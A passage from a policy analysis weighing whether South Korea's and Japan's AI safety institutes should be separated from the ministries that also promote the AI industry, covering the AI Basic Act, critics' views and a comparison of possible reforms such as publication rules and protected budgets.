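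Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported in *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* that the government adopted a framework for future AI laws in November. Ministries are to use the AI Basic Act and other existing laws first, and propose separate laws only for gaps such as defence and security. This favours Lee's approach of amending the Act over writing a new law for the institute, but it doesn't commit the government to supporting the amendment.

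### Rights groups and industry attack the same law

Most criticism of the Act concerns its rules rather than the ministry in charge of them. In a July 2026 overview of the Act, Seungmin Helen Lee reports that civil-society groups consider its thresholds ineffective and its penalties too weak to protect users. South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the Act's enforcement decree would probably leave loopholes. Human rights lawyers said the Act does not protect people from impersonation or fraud committed using AI. For example, if someone used AI to turn an ordinary photo into a sexual one, the Act would only require a label and fine the AI company for leaving it out.

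The overview does not list an objection to MSIT's dual role as promoter and regulator, although individual groups may have raised one. The nearest argument, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025), is that the Act combines the European emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on industry, but gives more weight to industry.

Lawmakers have said that 80–90% of the Act is devoted to promotion, according to Seungmin Helen Lee. That looks exaggerated, since the January 2026 version has 17 articles in its chapter on technology and industry and 10 in its chapter on ethics and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). But the Act does lean towards industry in other ways. It has an article on finding more money to promote the AI industry, while no article title mentions money for safety testing. Three articles have numbers that mark them as later insertions under Korean practice,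 and all three are in the industry chapter. They cover help with the cost of AI products and support for two kinds of research institute.

Industry's defenders dislike the combination for the opposite reason. 김세진 and 호단 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that putting strategy, promotion and regulation in one law magnifies the strengths and weaknesses of each. They praised the promotional part but feared that the regulatory part would undermine it. They said that rules that trigger reporting duties, such as the computing threshold and the "high-impact" label, create paperwork without making companies accountable. Rights groups have similarly complained that the Act checks documents and procedures more than the safety of the resulting system.

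South Korea's government has so far done more for critics from industry than for other critics. In a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply with the AI Basic Act, and one lawmaker had already suggested delaying it until 2029. The government kept the starting date but suspended fines for at least a year. The suspension is weak evidence that a regulator is more lenient when it also promotes the industry, because the EU has also delayed parts of its AI Act, which it was already introducing over several years.

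### The safety master plan

MSIT's main answer to its critics is a plan, provisionally called the national AI safety ecosystem master plan, that it promised to finish in December 2026. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean institute, said in December 2025 that the institute was already preparing such a plan, with the Act about to take effect (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*).

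By September 2026 MSIT was leading the work. 김미정 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, reported that a working council of about 25 people would meet from October to review a draft with three strategies:

- build a national system for managing AI safety
- strengthen the country's ability to respond to risks from advanced AI
- make AI safe in people's daily lives

Lee Jin-su, the MSIT official in charge of AI policy planning, said that South Korea had laid the groundwork for balancing innovation and safety and now needed a stronger national response to the risks of advanced AI, with measures that people in the field would accept. Lee thus conceded part of the critics' case about capacity, but did not say in these remarks whether the institute should stay in ETRI. The titles of the three strategies don't indicate this either.

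The council's membership is a reason to doubt that it will propose a separation. The safety institute is one of four public bodies that MSIT named as members. The others include the National Information Society Agency, which ran a benchmark in the contest for national models, and the standards body that helped test Kakao's model. Korean and foreign AI companies, a software industry association and a start-up forum also have seats. MSIT mentioned experts in technology and law but no consumer or human rights group, although one of the strategies is about ordinary people. Such a council can judge which tests companies would find practical, but it has less reason to ask whether the ministry that convened it should give up control of the institute.

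### Japan: a second supervisor

Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party has also asked for changes to its country's institute, and went into more detail than Lee Jeong-heon. Besides more staff, its emergency proposal of 19 December 2025 asked for four changes to how the institute works, as the Cabinet Office recorded:

- The Cabinet Office should supervise the institute's work jointly with METI.
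- Both should pay it stable operating grants.
- The institute should be able to hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority, at salaries above civil-service levels.
- Every ministry should send staff on loan, and those involved in digital policy should send several.

The party presented joint supervision as a way to secure full-time staff and reliable funding. It did not accuse METI of a conflict of interest, but the change would reduce METI's control over the institute. For example, if each sponsor paid half of the budget, a 20% cut to METI's grant would reduce the institute's funding by 10%, and the Cabinet Office would have the standing to question the cut.

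Staff loans would do less for independence, because officials on loan expect to return to their ministries, and some would come from METI. A limit on returning to METI, like the one Japan set for its nuclear regulators after Fukushima, would protect the institute's testers but make the loans much harder to arrange.

The government accepted the demand for more staff the same day, when Prime Minister Takaichi gave the order to aim for 200 staff. It is less clear what became of the demands for joint supervision and higher salaries. The institute's secretariat is still in IPA.

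Japan's parliament attached non-binding resolutions to the country's AI law in 2025. In its resolution, the upper house's cabinet committee asked the government to promote research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human values and intentions. It also asked the government to consider both the benefits of wider adoption and ways to minimise risk when carrying out AI policy.

The public would probably support closer oversight. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 77% of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make it safe to use. In the United States the figures were 67% and 30%. The Cabinet Office cited these results when it explained why Japan needed an AI law. However, most respondents would have had no opinion about where a testing institute belongs.

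It is unclear how far academics or members of parliament in Singapore have pressed the government on IMDA's support for both an AI model and the safety institute. Lee Jeong-heon's complaint about hiring would be harder to make in Singapore, where the testers work at a university. The more relevant reform would be a term in the centre's next grant letting it publish results without IMDA's approval.

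### What each reform would fix

Lee Jeong-heon and the Liberal Democratic Party want some of the same things, but their proposals cover only part of the possible reforms.

| Reform | Main benefit | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal body | Can hire staff and sign agreements in its own name | Needs its own administration; a ministry may still control its money |
| Move to the cabinet or leader's office | Distance from the promoting ministry; access to the top | Depends on what the leader wants |
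| Protected budget line | The host and ministry cannot quietly cut it | Does nothing for bad results |
| Publication rule | Bad results come out | Private developers may cooperate less |
| Outside board | Can protect the director and check the choice of tests | Companies may dominate it |
| Reporting to parliament | Makes cuts and missing results visible | Comes after the damage; results may become party ammunition |

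A separate legal body is the most thorough change, and it would suit a large institute better than a small one. ETRI and IPA handle tasks such as payroll and contracts for their institutes. If an independent institute of 30 people needed eight more for this work, its staff would grow by more than a quarter without adding any testing capacity. The burden would be much lighter for an institute of 200. A new legal body would also gain little independence if the science minister still appointed its director and set its budget, so the effect of Lee Jeong-heon's amendment would depend on its details.

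Moving the institute to the centre of government seems easier in Japan, where the prime minister already leads the AI Strategic Headquarters, which can ask other public bodies to cooperate. The president's AI committee would be the obvious host in South Korea, but its vice chair has called frontier AI a necessity for the country, so the institute would still answer to people who want a national champion.

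A protected budget line for safety would be more useful as a fixed sum for several years than as a share of other spending, even if the fixed sum were smaller. If safety received 1% of whatever MSIT spends on performance and infrastructure, it would have received about ₩61 billion in the 2027 draft, more than twice the planned safety-and-trust budget. Without one large purchase of processors, it would have received only ₩23 billion. An institute funded this way would have to hire people one year and dismiss them the next. The fixed sum should also be a minimum, because ministries may otherwise treat it as a ceiling.

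The easiest reform is a publication rule, which MSIT could add to the terms of its model contest without waiting for the Assembly. Each team would agree to let the institute publish its model's safety scores, by name and on a fixed date, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. METI could attach the same condition to its GENIAC subsidies, and IMDA to its support for MERaLiON. The main objection is that developers would stop cooperating. This objection is strongest for private companies deciding whether to show the institute an unreleased model, so the rule should probably not cover those tests at first.

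A publication rule would not stop an institute from choosing easy tests. An outside board could help by approving the yearly test plan, provided its members did not work for the developers. The AI Basic Act offers a better model for such a board than MSIT's council for the master plan, which would be a poor one. The Act already has an article on when members of the president's AI committee must withdraw from a decision.

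Parliaments could do more without creating a new institution. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker in South Korea, wants a yearly review of the AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*. It could include the institute's original budget request and a list of the models it had tested, with reasons for any missing scores. Ahn also thinks South Korea should focus less on a sovereign AI model and more on AI for particular uses. If the government agreed, it would have less to lose from a bad safety result, and the conflict of interest would ease even if the institute stayed with its current host.

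### What an independent institute might lose

The best argument against separation is that the institute is too small to survive on its own. It would have to compete for specialists without a large laboratory behind it, and rent computing power or ask to borrow it from its former ministry. It would also need someone to represent it abroad. Kim told 김 that access to unreleased models depends on diplomacy and rules, and that an independent body of 30 people has no embassies and cannot propose laws. MSIT signed the agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

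Kim's other plans also need government support. Kim wants a procedure for informing South Korea when an AI system causes an accident abroad that harms Korean users, so that it can investigate. Only governments could arrange this. None of the six reforms would by itself give the institute a right to see a private company's model or records.

The institute's record inside ETRI weakens this argument. After nearly two years there, it was still short of evaluators and servers, and by MSIT's count it had tested no model before release. Separation could still make things worse, especially during a move, but the institute has less to lose than one like Britain's would. Most of the help could also continue under a contract. ETRI could keep handling payroll and MSIT could lend processors for a fixed number of years, on terms that neither could withdraw after a bad report.

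Independence would help Kim achieve one of his ambitions. In September 2026 he told 김 that South Korea would be willing to evaluate American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries ever needed a third country to do it (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). Kim called this a hope for now, and said that South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to test it. That is a reason to stay close to the ministry that funds frontier AI.

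But skill alone would not make China and the United States accept the institute's verdict. China would have good reason to doubt an institute whose ministry has cooperation agreements with American developers, and both countries might suspect it of favouring the Korean models that compete with theirs. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, made a related point about AI companies that call their own documents standards, saying that writing a document is different from creating authority.

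South Korea should probably start with a publication rule and a fixed budget, which the institute could use right away, and make the institute a separate body once it has enough staff to run one. The risk of waiting is that MSIT will find it harder to give up the institute as the institute's findings become more important.
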